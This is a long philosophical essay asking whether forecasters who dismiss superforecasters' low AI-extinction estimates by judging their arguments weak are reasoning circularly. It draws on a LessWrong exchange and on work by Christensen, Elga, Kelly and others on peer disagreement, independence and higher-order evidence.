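# Using Your Own View to Dismiss Expert Forecasts: Is It Circular?

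## The question and the exchange that raised it

Forecasters who have worked through a question themselves often find that experts, or people with a proven record of prediction, disagree with them. Some change their estimate. Others examine the opposing arguments, judge them weak and keep their estimate. Critics call the second response circular, because the forecaster uses their own view of the question to decide how much weight to give the people who reject that view. The same problem arises for anyone who knows that better-credentialed people don't share their opinion, and philosophers discuss it in their work on disagreement and expert testimony.

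In early 2026, an exchange on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, set out the charge of circularity and the replies to it unusually plainly. Thomas Larsen, an AI researcher, wrote that the views of superforecasters (people with top records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions) on AI and its dangers should be "basically no update". He meant that learning these views should leave an informed person's probability estimates roughly unchanged. This matters because superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI far lower than specialists in AI risk do.

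Larsen publishes forecasts in this field himself. He is a research lead at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes scenarios of AI development. He earlier founded an advocacy group, the Center for AI Policy, and did safety research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He was one of the four writers of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a widely read scenario that traces month by month how a race to build AI more capable than people might end. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. He uses the term for the point at which an AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In July 2026 the group published *AI 2040: Plan A*, with Larsen as lead author. According to Qubit's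 *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026), members of the team put the probability that misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human ones, drives humanity extinct at between 10 and 30%. The superforecasters Larsen discounts have forecasts that compete with his group's. This explains why the charge of circularity came up, but it has no bearing on who is right.

### Four reasons to defer

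Deferring to someone means moving your probability towards theirs because of who they are, whether or not you accept their reasons. Larsen named four main grounds for deference and argued that none of them applies to superforecasters on AI.

The most familiar is a track record. Larsen wants the record to come from the domain in question, because people with sound judgement in their own field often hold wild opinions outside it. He thinks the superforecasters' record on AI is bad because they have repeatedly and heavily underestimated how fast AI systems would improve on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to score them. He adds that in one open forecasting contest about AI in 2025, all the top finishers he recognised were specialists in AI risk. He grants that counting only the names he knows is biased, and that he is not sure any superforecasters took part. He also acknowledges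 the objection that benchmark scores are a poor guide to AI's effects on the world. He doubts that superforecasters would have predicted, say, AI revenue well, but he knows of no systematic forecasts that would settle it.

The gap between superforecasters and domain experts is smaller than his post suggests. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and domain experts to estimate long-run risks to humanity. Its paper *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored their answers to 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. Both underestimated progress in AI. So the benchmark failures count against superforecasters, but they don't by themselves show that domain experts are more accurate.

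Larsen's next reason concerns how experts are selected. He will believe a mathematician's surprising claim about her own field even when he can't follow the proof, because mathematicians can check one another's work and the profession selects strictly for people who get it right. He also trusts historians on plain facts and engineers on how cars work. He trusts a discipline less the harder its claims are to verify, and he is not very inclined to defer to philosophers or sociologists. Forecasting tournaments also select for accuracy, but in his view far less strictly than mathematics does, and he gives more weight to what he has seen of superforecasters' performance on AI than to the fact that they were selected.

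Larsen also defers to people who make correct arguments. If someone regularly changes your mind with sound reasoning, you may trust their conclusions even where you can't follow every step. He had talked about AI with a few superforecasters, who struck him as smart and reasonable but not very knowledgeable about the subject. They mostly told him that new technologies rarely cause extinction. He thought stronger arguments about AI itself outweighed this, because a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) would be more like a new, smarter species than a new tool. He suggested that anyone tempted to defer to superforecasters should meet one and hear whether their reasoning has any grounding in technical reality.

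Larsen's last reason for deference is intelligence. He thinks someone honest and much smarter than you deserves substantial deference, although he notes that a few centuries ago this rule would have led people to adopt the superstitions of the smartest people of their time. He doesn't see such a gap in intelligence here, and he thinks being a superforecaster earns no more deference for intelligence than a perfect score on the SAT, the American college admission test.

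He also gave a different kind of reason for deferring less. If everyone keeps adjusting towards everyone else's views, a group produces fewer new ideas, and opinions spread from person to person while losing their justification. He would prefer people to state their own view, even if it is somewhat less accurate on average, because others learn more from it. This is advice about what to say in a discussion, so a person could follow it fully and still privately hold, or act on, a probability that gives the superforecasters some weight.

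### Inside views, outside views and base rates

The quarrel that followed depended on a distinction between inside and outside views, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo set out in the early 1990s. Suppose a couple planning a new kitchen list the jobs (strip out the old units, move the wiring, tile, fit the cupboards), estimate how long each will take and arrive at five weeks. That is an inside view, a forecast built from the details of the case at hand. Or they could ignore the list and ask ten neighbours how long their kitchens took. If eight of the ten kitchens took longer than five weeks, the couple should expect theirs to take longer too, even if they cannot say which job will go wrong. That is an outside view, a forecast built from how similar cases turned out. The neighbours' kitchens are the reference class, the set of past cases used for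 comparison. The base rate is how often an outcome occurred in that class, here 80% for running past five weeks.

The outside view requires judgment, because someone has to choose which neighbours to compare. Perhaps only three of the ten moved a wall, as the couple intend to, and those three took four months. After months of practice, Linch (2020) concluded in *Some learnings I had from forecasting in 2020* that good outside views are often hard to form, and observed that many people in rationalist circles think outside views are easy to come by.

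People also use "outside view" for a forecast built from what other forecasters say, as when the couple ask three builders for an estimate and average the answers. The LessWrong exchange involves both senses. For Larsen, the superforecasters' opinion is an outside view because it comes from other forecasters. The superforecasters he spoke to were themselves taking an outside view of AI in the other sense, reasoning from how past technologies turned out. Superforecasters first emerged from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in a forecasting tournament run for US intelligence agencies. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* lists use of the outside view among the things the project taught its forecasters. The method served them well in the tournament, where the project beat the official control group by 60% in the first year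 and 78% in the second. There is much less past data to use when forecasting AI catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, superforecasters and experts gave similar answers wherever the past data was clear and disagreed only about things that had never happened.

### The objection and Larsen's two answers

The objection came from Noah Birnbaum, a student of philosophy and economics at the University of Chicago who founded a rationality group there. He agreed that the benchmark failures were real evidence against superforecasters, and that Larsen and several other AI forecasters had been more right. But he asked how far that evidence should move anyone, and whether the questions on which those people had done better resembled the claims about AI risk now at issue. He also thought Larsen's appeal to the quality of arguments was "somewhat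 circular". Larsen has his own ideas about what it means to reason well about AI, and the superforecasters disagree with him. Birnbaum wrote that rejecting their view because of those ideas is "partially bootstrapping from your own beliefs to dismiss theirs". In epistemology, bootstrapping means gaining confidence in a source's reliability by checking its outputs only against themselves, and the source in question here is Larsen's own judgement about AI.

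Larsen gave two answers. Birnbaum had taken him to hold that object-level reasoning, meaning argument about the disputed question itself and not about who is reliable, makes base rates obsolete. Larsen said that this was not his point, and that "the action is mostly in selecting the right base rate". He thinks AI belongs with new species more than with ordinary technologies. In his first post he had written of object-level arguments making the superforecasters' base rates obsolete, so the answer revises his wording as well as explaining it. With that revision, both sides accept that past cases should guide the forecast, but they disagree about which ones. A commenter in another LessWrong discussion, *Are extreme probabilities for p doom epistemically justifed* ("p doom" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe), asked the worried side to go through the candidate base rates, argue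 for the most relevant ones, and write the process down so that sceptics could contest it line by line.

In his other answer, Larsen "definitely" agreed that he was bootstrapping from his views to dismiss the superforecasters' views, but he denied that this made the argument circular. He argued that one proper reason to defer to people is that they make correct arguments. He could only use his own judgment to assess whether the superforecasters did, and he judged that they did not. He said there might be other reasons to defer to them, but the criticized passage concerned only whether their arguments were correct.

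That limit narrows what either side can establish. "Basically no update" requires all four grounds to fail, and some of them depend little on Larsen's picture of AI. Anyone can compare a benchmark forecast with the actual score, whatever they think about new species. If the charge of circularity is right, Larsen loses his complaint about the superforecasters' arguments but keeps his complaint about their record. If it is wrong, he has shown only that one reason for deferring to them is missing, which doesn't make their opinion worthless.

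### Three claims in one

Much of the heat in disputes like this comes from running together three claims:

- "Their arguments seem wrong to me."
- "So I have no reason to defer to them."
- "So their disagreement is no evidence against me."

An argument can seem wrong to someone without being wrong, and Larsen was generalising from a small number of conversations. Another participant in the thread pointed out that Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the tournament team, had published reviews by 17 superforecasters of a long report on AI risk, which offer a fuller sample of their reasoning. People may also have better grounds than they can put into words. In a separate post, Birnbaum described arguing with a friend who expected advanced AI to arrive later than he did. She resisted one point after another, and he came to think the reason was a strong prior, the probability she held before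 hearing his case. He did not find this plainly irrational, because a person with a well-founded prior may reasonably suspect that a persuasive argument against it has a flaw she cannot yet name. He adds that this looks like motivated reasoning from the outside, and often is. A superforecaster who gives a feeble reply to the case that AI will cause human extinction may be in the same position as Birnbaum's friend.

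Someone who judges the arguments correctly may still have reason to defer. In Larsen's own example, he believes the mathematician without assessing her proof. The note *Epistemic deference* lists several ways to choose whom to trust. One is to check a sample of the person's arguments. The others are to look at the person's results in bets and predictions, their performance in other fields, or whom other intelligent people trust, none of which requires assessing the arguments. The note also says that knowing the full story can make deference unnecessary, but this requires knowing the reasoning behind the rival positions as well as one's own.

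The claim that the disagreement is no evidence at all goes further still. In most of Larsen's examples, deferring means accepting a conclusion more or less whole, and a forecaster can decline to do that but still adjust the forecast a little. Suppose one neighbour tells the couple that their kitchen will take ten weeks because builders are lazy. The argument is poor, but he has watched a dozen kitchens go in along the street, so the couple would be wise to add a week or two to their plan, even if they accept neither his figure nor his theory of builders. His opinion would be worthless as evidence only if he were just as likely to say "ten weeks" whether the job was going to take five weeks or ten, for example because he says it about every job.

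Larsen's complaint about the superforecasters comes close to this. People who answer every question about a new technology by noting that technologies rarely cause extinction will give the same low number for a harmless one and a lethal one, so we learn little about AI from their number. But to establish that the superforecasters are doing this, Larsen would need to show that their estimates don't respond to facts about AI, which he can't do just by finding their arguments weak.

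## The case that it is circular

Birnbaum's complaint has a close counterpart in the philosophy of disagreement. David Christensen (2011), in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, traces the main split in that field to whether you may use your own reasoning about a disputed question when judging how seriously to take someone who disagrees with you about it. Philosophers who say yes can hold steadfast views, on which disagreement with an equally capable person need not change your view much. Those who say no tend towards conciliatory views, on which it often should. Christensen holds that you should set aside your own reasoning on a question when judging a dissenter's reliability on it, a principle he calls Independence.

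The principle exists to block a particular kind of reasoning. Someone who believes a claim P learns that a colleague denies it. He reasons that P is true, so she is wrong about it and he can ignore her, however reliable she usually is. She is wrong if P is true, but anyone could use the same reasoning to dismiss anyone who disagrees with them. Christensen points out that a layman could use it to dismiss large numbers of people whom he himself regards as experts.

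### The restaurant bill

His standard example, Mental Math, involves epistemic peers, people who think each other equally likely to be right if they disagree. After dinner, two friends agree to add a 20% tip, split the bill and round each share up to the next dollar. Each works out the share in their head. When their answers have differed in the past, a calculator has shown each of them right about half the time, and neither is unusually tired or drunk tonight. One gets $43 and the other $45. Most philosophers on both sides of the debate agree that the first friend should now be much less sure of $43 and think the two answers about equally likely.

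Suppose the bill was $71.20. Half of that is $35.60, the tip on it is $7.12, and the total of $42.72 rounds up to $43. The first friend got it right, and she might say, "Our shares are $42.72 before rounding, so $45 can't be correct." Her argument starts from a step in her calculation rather than from the disputed answer, but that makes it no better. If she had made a mistake in the multiplication, she would have argued just as confidently from a different number. Independence therefore sets aside the reasoning as well as the conclusion.

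Critics including Thomas Kelly object that a correct calculation is a better reason than a mistaken one and should count for more. Christensen replies that if she counted the calculation at full strength, nothing could lower her confidence, because a bill of $71.20 makes $43 certain however often people make mistakes. Even a crowd of people with proven skill at arithmetic who all got $45 couldn't lower it. Nearly everyone agrees that such a crowd should, so she has to set the calculation at least partly aside. If she was less than certain of $43 before her friend spoke, because people often make mistakes in mental arithmetic, she was already doing this.

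The same fault can occur even when nobody disagrees. In *Formulating Independence* (2019), Christensen describes Alicia, who draws a logical conclusion from two things a reliable source has told her and is 99% confident in it. She then learns that someone had slipped her a drug. People who take it feel perfectly clear-headed, but 30% of the conclusions they confidently draw from this kind of reasoning are wrong. Her confidence should drop to about 70%. She can't argue that the premises prove the conclusion, that she believes the conclusion, and that the drug therefore hasn't affected her today. That argument would be absurd even if her logic were perfect. So the objection to circular dismissal applies whenever people use a piece of reasoning to show that the same reasoning is reliable, and it doesn't depend on any duty of respect towards dissenters.

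### A hundred horse races

Adam Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, asks what would follow if you were entitled to favour yourself in disputes with a peer. In his example, you and a friend watch a long series of races between two horses, and at the start you think you are equally good at judging them. After each race you both write down the winner without conferring, and nobody tells you the official results. At the end you compare lists. Elga supposes for the sake of argument that, for each race on which you differ, you are entitled to be 70% confident that you were right.

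After one disagreement you have a little evidence that you are the better judge, since you probably called that race correctly and she probably didn't. The evidence builds up as the disagreements do. If we treat the races as separate gambles, the figures are:

| Disagreements | Races you expect to have called correctly | Probability that your record is better than hers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 70% |
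| 10 | 7 | 85% |
| 30 | 21 | 98% |
| 100 | 70 | 99.998% |

If you give yourself a 70% chance of being right in each of 100 disagreements with your friend, the chance that she has matched or beaten you overall is about 1 in 45,000. You will be almost certain that you have the better record, and you will conclude that you are the better judge, without having checked a single result. If your friend favours herself by the same margin, she will be just as certain of the opposite from the same two lists. Elga calls this absurd and concludes that the 70% was never justified. Unless you already had some reason to think yourself the better judge, you should give each of you an even chance of being right.

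With a smaller margin, the same result just takes more disagreements. If you were 55% confident of being right in each race, 1,000 disagreements would make you about 99.9% sure of having the better record. The exact figures depend on treating the races as independent. If mistakes tend to cluster, perhaps because one of you has poor eyesight, the chance that you are ahead is lower, but you would still expect to have been right 70 times in 100. Even if you really did call far more of the races correctly, comparing the lists gave you no evidence of it.

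Elga extends the argument from races to any claim that two people judge on the same evidence. A forecaster might compare her answers with the superforecasters' on a hundred questions about AI in 2100, mark each difference as probably their mistake, and end up almost certain that they are bad at forecasting AI. None of the questions has resolved, so she can't check her marking against scores, as she could with the benchmark forecasts.

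Elga's argument has the same form as an objection to reliabilism, the theory that a reliable method can give you knowledge even if you don't know that it is reliable. A man with good colour vision looks at a red wall. According to reliabilism, he thereby knows that the wall is red. He also knows that it looks red to him, so he concludes that his colour vision was right this time. He does the same with fifty more walls and concludes that his colour vision is excellent. But he has only checked his colour vision against itself, and a colour-blind man who did the same would also have found no errors. Jonathan Vogel called this procedure bootstrapping, and Stewart Cohen called what it yields "easy knowledge".

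The two cases differ in that the man with the walls learns nothing, whereas every disagreement about a race shows that one of the judges made a mistake, though not which one. Martin Justin (2025), in *More Hope for Conciliationism*, discusses the philosopher David Enoch, who accepts Elga's supposedly absurd result, arguing that everyone has to start from their own beliefs. Justin objects that Enoch uses the disagreement twice, as a reason to doubt the disputed belief and as a reason to trust the other person less.

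### What you would have said beforehand

An even split can't be right in every case, and Elga refines his rule to allow for this. Suppose your friend can't think straight in hot weather. Before the race you would have said that, if the two of you disagreed on a hot day, there was an 80% chance that she would be the one mistaken. When that happens, you should be 80% confident in your own answer. The refined rule is:

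P(I am right, now that I know we disagree) = P₀(I am right, given that we disagree in circumstances C)

Here P₀ is what you would think of the other person if you set aside your detailed reasoning on the disputed question and what you know of her view and reasoning. You need not have held this opinion at any earlier time, since you may have settled the question years before you met her.

The circumstances C can include how much coffee each of you has drunk, how confident you both were, and, if your friend often forgets to carry 1s, whether the sum involves carrying many of them. They can't include the steps of your reasoning, because to judge those you would have to think the question through again, and the rule would then reduce to "take account of all your evidence".

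You may also take into account how absurd the other person's answer seems to you. Suppose you calculate that your share of a modest dinner is $28, and your friend says it is $280. You may stay confident, because before doing the sum you would have expected that when an answer seems insane to you, the other person has usually made the mistake. But if she finds your $28 just as insane, and each of you has had to concede about half the time in past disagreements of this kind, you should go back to even odds.

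### Where Larsen's reasoning breaks the rule

Independence restricts how you rate other people. You can still think about AI, report what you conclude, and say "their arguments seem wrong to me".

The problem begins with the step to "so I have no reason to defer to them." Larsen finds the superforecasters' appeal to past technologies weak because he compares superintelligence to a new species. But that comparison is also part of his own case for expecting danger, and the superforecasters don't accept it. He is therefore doing what the diner does when she says the shares are $42.72 before rounding.

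His narrower claim, that he lacks one reason to defer, isn't circular. His argument becomes circular when he treats the superforecasters' failure to persuade him as a sign that they are unreliable. He needs a step like this to get from "I wasn't persuaded" to "basically no update".

The further conclusion that their disagreement is no evidence against him has the same flaw if he reaches it this way. He might still reach it from their record on AI, if that record were bad enough to make their forecasts uninformative.

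Elga's refined rule gives Larsen a little more room to dismiss the superforecasters. Under this rule, he sets aside his reasoning about AI and judges how likely he would be to be right in a dispute with people who have excellent records on geopolitics and poor ones on AI benchmarks, and whose arguments seem weak to him. Arguments that seem weak often are, so his reaction is some evidence in his favor. But superforecasters who have read the case for AI catastrophe and still give it a very low probability presumably find that case weak too. This puts Larsen closer to the position of the friends who each find the other's answer insane, and he needs something besides his reaction to justify favoring his own view.

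### What can still count against a dissenter

He can appeal to resolved forecasts, which are the clearest evidence, and to training. He can also point to signs of carelessness, such as a reviewer who misstates the argument he is rejecting or gives probabilities that don't add up. Larsen's impression that superforecasters don't know much about AI also counts, as long as it rests on matters that both sides accept, such as how companies train their models.

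A commenter in the LessWrong thread who used to work for the forecasting site Metaculus offered evidence of this kind. He had often asked professional forecasters about AI risk and found that they hardly knew the arguments and had no interest in engaging with them. You can check whether people have heard an argument without first deciding whether it is a good one. But he had earlier attributed the forecasters' low numbers to their "not understanding" the problem, and a colleague had replied that they might simply disagree. This difference matters for independence, because "they don't understand it" can easily mean "it didn't convince them".

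You may also use facts about how you reached your answer. In another of Christensen's restaurant cases, a diner works out the bill on paper, checks it several times with a reliable calculator and gets $43 every time. Her friend appears to take the same care and announces $45. Most people think the diner should stick to $43. Christensen argues that this is consistent with Independence, despite appearances, because she could have planned her response before seeing the bill. Two people who check this carefully almost never sincerely report different answers, so something strange must have happened. She knows that she isn't joking, drunk or just going through the motions, but she can't be as sure about her friend. The argument works only because her method is reliable enough to rule out ordinary slips. Christensen warns that this permission does not carry over to controversial questions. There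 is no comparably reliable method for working out the long-run effects of AI.

Repeated disagreement can also count against the other person, if you had reason to trust yourself more from the start. Christensen imagines a world in which everyone owns a different almanac. Of these, 99% are right 98% of the time, and the other 1%, published by Acme, are right 1% of the time. You have good reason to think yours is one of the accurate ones, but a stranger's almanac contradicts it on some fact. If all the entries are yes-or-no claims and the errors are independent, your confidence in your own entry should fall from 98% to about 60%. If the stranger's almanac also contradicts yours on the next two facts you look up, your confidence in the first entry should rise above 99%, because the stranger almost certainly has an Acme almanac.

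This looks like the horse races, except that you knew something about your publisher before you opened either book. In the same way, a long run of disagreements with superforecasters could count mainly against them if Larsen had reasons from outside the dispute to trust his own side more. The disagreements alone can't provide those reasons, though the benchmark record might.

Independence also leaves open how far you should revise your view once you have assessed the other person. Christensen suggests that this depends on how strong your independent reasons are for thinking they are well informed and likely to have reasoned well. He imagines a man in a foil hat who says that nearly everyone is deluded and that Elvis told him so from a waffle. You disagree with him about so much that you have little independent basis for judging him, and therefore little reason to change your mind. Elga raises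 a similar problem with Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and almost everything connected with it. You have plenty of independent evidence for judging superforecasters, since their record on geopolitics doesn't depend on anyone's view of AI.

### Is the principle too strict?

Errol Lord (2013), in *From Independence to Conciliationism*, argues that Independence is false. In one example, you have moved into a flat where post keeps arriving for Adams, a former tenant. A sorter at the post office sees the letters and believes that Adams still lives there. You can obviously dismiss her belief, because you know that only you and your roommate live in the flat. But that is your original reason for thinking Adams has gone, so under Independence you must set it aside. A defender can reply that you may still point out that you have more evidence than the sorter. Lord finds it bizarre that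 you may mention having the evidence but may not say what it is.

Lord then tries narrower versions of the principle. He argues that restricting it to people with the same evidence fails too, because a philosophy teacher can surely correct a student's reading of a passage by pointing to the sentence that settles it. He concedes that a version restricted to epistemic peers has no uncontroversial counterexamples, but he rejects it as well. In his view, if your roommate had all your evidence and still insisted that Adams lived with you, you could dismiss him based on that evidence.

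The post office case is persuasive, but it helps Larsen only with some superforecasters. The sorter doesn't know who lives in the flat, and would presumably change her mind as soon as you told her. A superforecaster who has never heard the arguments for AI risk may be in her position, but one who knows them well and still rejects them isn't missing a fact of that kind.

Defenders of Independence have responded by making it more precise. Christensen now says that you should set aside the direct bearing of your evidence on the disputed claim, not the evidence itself. If your friend is bad at sums with 7s and the bill has three 7s, you may consider the 7s when judging her answer. Justin would have you set aside only the reasoning that the disagreement calls into question. In his example, an editor whom Rory considers her equal on common historical knowledge tells her that the Black Death never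 happened. She can't appeal to what everybody learns at school, but she can rely on a detailed article she has read that he may not have. Justin admits that the boundary is unclear, for instance when she vividly remembers a particular lesson. On his version, Larsen could appeal to technical knowledge that superforecasters lack and don't dispute, but not to the comparison with a new species.

Another argument for Independence appeals to accuracy. According to *Anticipating Failure and Avoiding It*, we can predict that trying to use the evidence excluded by principles like Independence will make our beliefs less accurate on average. The restaurant bill shows how this could happen. The diner has been right in half of her past disagreements. If she stays 95% confident in her answer every time, the average squared gap between her stated probability and the truth is about 0.45 (lower is better).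 If she drops to 50%, it is 0.25. She would do better still by holding firm only when her sum was correct, but she can't follow that policy because her sums look correct to her every time.

Chaturvedi and Kashyap, in *Conciliation without Command* (2026), treat Independence as a rule about managing your own beliefs. They reject the idea that you have to revise because the other person has standing to demand it, and point out that the pressure to revise is the same when that person is absent. On this account, Larsen would have to deal with the superforecasters' estimates even if he knew only their published numbers. They add that even Kelly's rival view, on which you weigh the original evidence together with the disagreement, needs something like Independence to work.

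Nobody has yet found a fully satisfactory rule for how evidence of your own mistakes should affect you. Bradley (2025), in *Higher-Order Evidence and Normative Contextualism*, notes that attempts to state one exactly have run into problems. He proposes that the meaning of "ought" shifts with context, so that different answers are true in different contexts.

Christensen raises a difficulty that he doesn't know how to solve. In his example, Isaac is sure that his country's president is a habitual liar, but he also loathes the man and realises that this may be distorting his judgment. Independence requires him to set aside his opinion of the president when he assesses how reliable the president's defenders are. But he knows that his loathing is likely to distort that assessment too. An AI researcher who has published forecasts of catastrophe faces the same problem when rating superforecasters,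 and so does a superforecaster whose reputation depends on a very low forecast.

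## The case that judging experts by their arguments is legitimate

Christensen grants that people have to criticise their beliefs from within those same beliefs, because they have no other way to think. Defenders of Larsen's method can start from this point and argue that a forecaster who has studied a question and found good reasons for her answer shouldn't ignore those reasons just because somebody disagrees. Philosophers have developed this argument in several ways, some of which help Larsen much more than others.

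### Counting the original evidence

In 2005 Thomas Kelly defended what Elga calls the right-reasons view. On this view, if two people study the same evidence and only one reads it correctly, that person may keep her opinion and the other should adopt it. One commenter in a related online discussion made a similar argument about the 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters gave human extinction from AI a very low probability. The commenter wrote that, whether or not the procedures were reasonable, "they're getting the wrong object-level answer in this case".

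Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, no longer thinks that being right is enough to justify staying just as confident when others disagree. He imagines a mathematician who, working alone, proves a famous conjecture. Her proof is sound, but a colleague examines it carefully and says that it fails. Three more colleagues independently reach the same verdict. Kelly thinks she should now be less certain, even though all four are mistaken, because misleading evidence is still evidence. He adds that the first verdict must already have made some difference. If she could remain just as certain after hearing it, she could do the same after each later one, and no number of colleagues would ever lower her certainty.

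Kelly therefore holds the total evidence view, under which your belief should depend on both the original evidence and the conclusions that people drew from it. His opponents, including Elga, hold the equal weight view, under which a peer's opinion should count for as much as your own. In Kelly's main example, two people, whom Christensen names Right and Wrong, study the same evidence about some claim. The evidence supports a probability of 0.2. Right arrives at that figure and Wrong at 0.8. If they meet in the middle, both end at 0.5. Kelly agrees that Wrong should come down, and even that Right should go up a little, but he denies that they should move equally far, because it matters what the evidence supported. He thinks both should end up somewhere between 0.2 and 0.5.

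In Christensen's version of another of Kelly's examples, Wrong assigns a probability of 0.7 and his colleague Wronger assigns 0.9, when the evidence again supports 0.2. They compare their opinions and settle on 0.8. If splitting the difference were enough to make an opinion reasonable, two people who had both misread the evidence could reach a reasonable belief just by averaging their opinions. Kelly doubts that rational belief is "so easy to come by".

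This gives Larsen a respectable defence. If the technical evidence favours comparing AI to a new species, then on Kelly's view Larsen doesn't have to move halfway towards the superforecasters' position. He may also cite his own arguments, because they are part of what he should base his judgement on.

Christensen agrees that Wrong and Wronger are not rational at 0.8. But he thinks a rule about disagreement covers only one piece of evidence, the other person's opinion, and that someone can respond correctly to that evidence without being rational overall. A navigator who corrects properly for the current will still miss the harbour if she mistook her starting point. In the first example, Wrong has responded properly to Right's opinion but hasn't corrected his original mistake. Right's 0.5 is roughly what it should be, because she read the original evidence correctly and then received further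 evidence that happened to be misleading.

Kelly replies by asking how one of them can be rational and the other not when, after the meeting, Right and Wrong have the same evidence and the same 0.5. Christensen answers that the same fact can bear differently on different people. Suppose he is in a drug trial and there is a 50% chance that he swallowed a pill that ruins people's algebra without their noticing. He should doubt his answer to an algebra problem, but a bystander who solves the same problem can ignore his pill. Similarly, Right can check her reading of the evidence against Wrong's opinion, but not against her own. An onlooker who saw the evidence and both opinions should end up below 0.5, because one opinion supports the onlooker's reading and the other opposes it. Right has only Wrong's dissent as a check, so she should go all the way to 0.5.

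Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, argues that this reply is a weaker defense than it seems. If Right leaves out her own opinion, she weighs the original evidence against Wrong's opinion. These need not balance, and he thinks the evidence will usually be stronger. For Wrong, the evidence and Right's opinion both support her view, so he should adopt it completely. According to Weatherson, nobody reacts that way to the examples that made the equal weight view attractive.

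Weatherson also applies the equal weight view to itself. Capable philosophers reject it, so by their own rule its supporters should be only about half confident in it. In his example, two friends have heard the same rumours about whether an injured baseball star will play. Apollo puts the probability at 0.7, which is what the evidence supports, and Telemachus puts it at 0.3. Apollo should move to 0.5 on the equal weight view and stay at 0.7 on the right-reasons view. If he is equally confident in the two views, 0.6 looks like a sensible compromise. But supporters of the right-reasons view reject that compromise as well, so his confidence in the equal weight view should halve again, to 0.25, and so on towards zero. Apollo can prevent this by refusing to compromise about the equal weight view itself. Weatherson asks why he may not then refuse to compromise about some ordinary question instead.

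By 2013 Weatherson thought the argument counted against only one way of supporting the equal weight view, not the view itself. The argument is still awkward for anyone who wants Larsen to defer on every contested question, because the rule requiring such deference is itself contested.

None of this helps Larsen find out whether he is Right or Wrong. Kelly discusses a case similar to Larsen's conversations with superforecasters. You meet someone in a seminar who seems sensible. Over the term you often disagree, and his arguments and replies to objections seem weak to you. By the end you no longer think of him as a peer. Kelly says this can be reasonable if the arguments really are weak, but not if you are too attached to your own conclusion to see their merits. He admits that the two situations may feel exactly alike.

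Elga would call the demotion absurd in both situations, because comparing your answers with a friend's gives you no evidence about who did better. Kelly replies that the horse-race argument works only against people who have a policy of favouring themselves, at 70% or any other fixed figure. He has no such policy, and he thinks the evidence will sometimes show that you are more likely to be mistaken than your friend. This answers Elga, but a forecaster who follows Kelly's advice will do only as well as she reads the evidence.

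Kelly also thinks that the original evidence counts for less as more peers give their opinions, and for almost nothing once there are enough of them. This holds only if the peers reached their opinions independently. He borrows an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that almost everyone of his generation trained at Oxford accepted a certain distinction between two types of truth, while most of those trained at Harvard rejected it. Cohen couldn't believe that this was an accident. If students took their view from their teachers, their opinions add little evidence beyond the teachers' own. Larsen could discount superforecasters for the same reason if they take their view of AI from one another, and the superforecasters could discount AI researchers who learned to worry from the same few people.

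### Answers that look absurd

Sometimes a person's answer seems to be enough reason to dismiss their opinion. If you calculate that your share of a modest dinner is $28 and a friend says $280, Elga thinks you can stay confident, because you would have expected an insane-looking answer to be wrong. Kelly thinks he can explain such cases more simply. In the version he discusses, you say $43 and your friend says $450, which is more than the whole bill. You know the total, so you know she is wrong, and her opinion counts for almost nothing beside that knowledge.

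Bogardus (2009), in *A Vindication of the Equal-Weight View*, also defends the equal weight view, but he rejects Elga's treatment of this case. Elga's rule can bring you back to even odds when each of you finds the other's answer insane. Bogardus finds this deeply implausible if your friend's answer exceeds the bill. You reach $43 through memory and several steps of mental arithmetic. You rely on these much as you would rely on a thermometer, and a friend's equally good thermometer deserves the same trust. But you can see directly that one share doesn't cost more than the whole bill. Bogardus compares this to feeling pain. Suppose a neuroscientist has connected your brain to another person's so that you both have the same sensations, and you both usually report them correctly. If you are in agony and the other person reports no pain, you shouldn't doubt that you are in pain.

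The diner who checks her sum repeatedly can't just see that the answer is $43, yet many people think she may stick to it when her equally careful friend says $45. Ernest Sosa and Jennifer Lackey take cases like this to count against Independence. The diner suspects her friend only because the friend said $45, and that is suspicious only if the diner's own sum is right. Christensen replies that she can rule out strange explanations of the disagreement, such as that she is joking or drunk, but can't rule them out for her friend. This hardly helps her in mental arithmetic, where an ordinary slip is much likelier than a joke. It helps more after repeated checks, which make slips so unlikely that the strange explanations are nearly all that remain.

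Some invented numbers show how much depends on this. Say there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that something strange has led your friend to give a wrong answer, and a 1 in 10,000 chance that it has happened to you, because you know more about your own state. Treat the possible mistakes as independent, and suppose that exactly one of you is wrong. The last column gives the chance that it is your friend:

| Task | Chance that either person makes an ordinary mistake | Chance that your friend is the one who is wrong |
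|---|---|---|
| Mental arithmetic | 5% | 50.5% |
| Repeated checks with a calculator | 1 in a million | 91% |
| A controversial forecast | 30% | 50.1% |

Knowing that you are sober and sincere raises your chance of being right by 41 percentage points above even odds when both of you have checked the bill, but by only a tenth of a point when careful people get the question wrong 30% of the time. The 30% is a guess, since nobody knows how often careful people go wrong about the long-run effects of AI, but it would have to be tiny before Larsen could reason like the diner. Christensen adds that people virtually never disagree about things they can be this sure of, whereas informed people disagree about AI risk all the time.

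Bogardus doubts that even the diner satisfies Independence. She knows that she checked carefully only by remembering her reasoning, he argues, so she hasn't really set it aside. He was writing about an earlier version of Christensen's account, applied to the $450 answer, but his objection also applies here. Christensen distinguishes between relying on facts about how you reasoned and relying on what the reasoning showed. The diner can remember that she did the sum five times without relying on the $43 result.

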